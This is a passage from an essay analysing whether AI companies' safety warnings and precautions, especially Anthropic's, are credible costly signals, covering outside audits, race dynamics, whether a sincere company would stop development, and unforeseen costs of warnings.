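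An insincere company would also have had reasons to announce the measures. Better security has commercial value, and Anthropic's reputation among people worried about AI needed repair. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If the measures help Anthropic keep researchers, that benefit is part of the market reward in the model above.

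Letting outside evaluators read a company's internal data may be a better signal than the delay, because a company that has exaggerated its precautions may be found out, while an honest one loses little. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking for signals that are as close to "unfakeable" as possible. One of its examples is a gazelle leaping high in front of a predator, which a weak gazelle cannot do.

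Anthropic has already let the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) review internal data and interview its staff. Ortutay reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, though investors may have liked it. So Anthropic was willing to let outsiders publish facts that complicate its message.

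### Would a sincere company stop?

Newport argues that none of these measures is enough. If AI companies believe their products might destroy humanity, he writes, the only moral response is to stop at once and use all their resources to stop every other laboratory. If they don't, they are profiting from the anxiety of millions of people. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Stratechery raises similar questions about why Anthropic released Fable if the closely related Mythos was so dangerous, and why it then fought a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Still, Stratechery finds Anthropic's actions understandable and the way it justifies them more unusual.

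The usual reply is that less careful rivals would continue. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this by supposing that things go well with 80% probability if Anthropic develops the most powerful AI first, and 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, the chance of a good outcome is about 67% if it stays in the race and 60% if it quits while the others continue. Someone who believes these figures can be terrified of AI and still think it right to keep building it.

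Anthropic's presence may, however, make everyone else hurry. If that lowers both probabilities by ten percentage points, the chance of a good outcome with Anthropic in the race is about 57%, and Anthropic would do better to stop. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks the good influence outweighs this. Nolan reports that some safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic argue it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that improves itself. Disagreement about this effect could by itself explain why equally frightened people disagree about whether to stop. Most companies probably also overestimate how much safer they are than their rivals.

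The claim that rivals would continue has some support. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories know the industry well, but many would lose their jobs or a lot of money if their employers stopped.

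Newport also leaves out the options between stopping and carrying on. Lifland wants research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that fails, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But he doesn't specify what finding would trigger a stop, so outsiders would find it hard to show that he had broken that promise.

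The reply about rivals shows that a sincere company might continue, but an insincere company can give the same reply. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that one in five sincere companies would stop but no insincere company would. If the company continues, the observer should lower the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 44%. Newport is right that continuing is evidence against a company's sincerity, but the evidence is weak unless most sincere companies would stop.

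Stopping would be much stronger evidence that the warnings are sincere. Few people would accuse a company worth more than $1 trillion of marketing if it closed its main business out of fear. The shock might even persuade governments to restrain the remaining companies, a benefit that the calculation with 80% and 60% does not include. But the company could send this signal only once, and if governments did nothing, it would then have less money and influence.

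### Costs that nobody expected

A warning can lose a company a lot of money without being a costly signal. An insincere executive might issue a warning because they expect it to make money, and be wrong. The loss would be evidence of a bad forecast, but it wouldn't tell us whether the executive is afraid of AI. To judge sincerity, we need to know how much the executive expected the warning to cost when deciding to speak.

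CSET notes that signals can be "inadvertently costly", and its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. An official who sees a company suffer after a warning may therefore assume that it knowingly made a sacrifice when it had misjudged its audience. Even if the 2023 statement had contributed to the government's penalties against Anthropic in 2026, those penalties would not show that the statement's signatories meant what they said. Similarly, Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022 is weaker evidence of its beliefs if the company did not foresee how much it would lose.

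Repeating a warning after its harm to the company becomes clear is better evidence of sincerity. Amodei called for a slowdown again a month after Anthropic had warned investors that its executives' statements could hurt it politically, so he knew the risk of speaking out. But an insincere executive might also have accepted that risk if he expected to gain more from investors or recruits. Falling silent after years of warnings might have hurt the company too, because critics would have taken it as an admission that the earlier warnings were marketing.

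Unexpected gains don't make an act less sincere. AI shares had fallen after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, so he had little reason to expect Anthropic's shares to rise 7% when the market opened on November 30. If Anthropic delays another model, it will know how investors reacted last time, so the delay will be less convincing evidence of sincerity.
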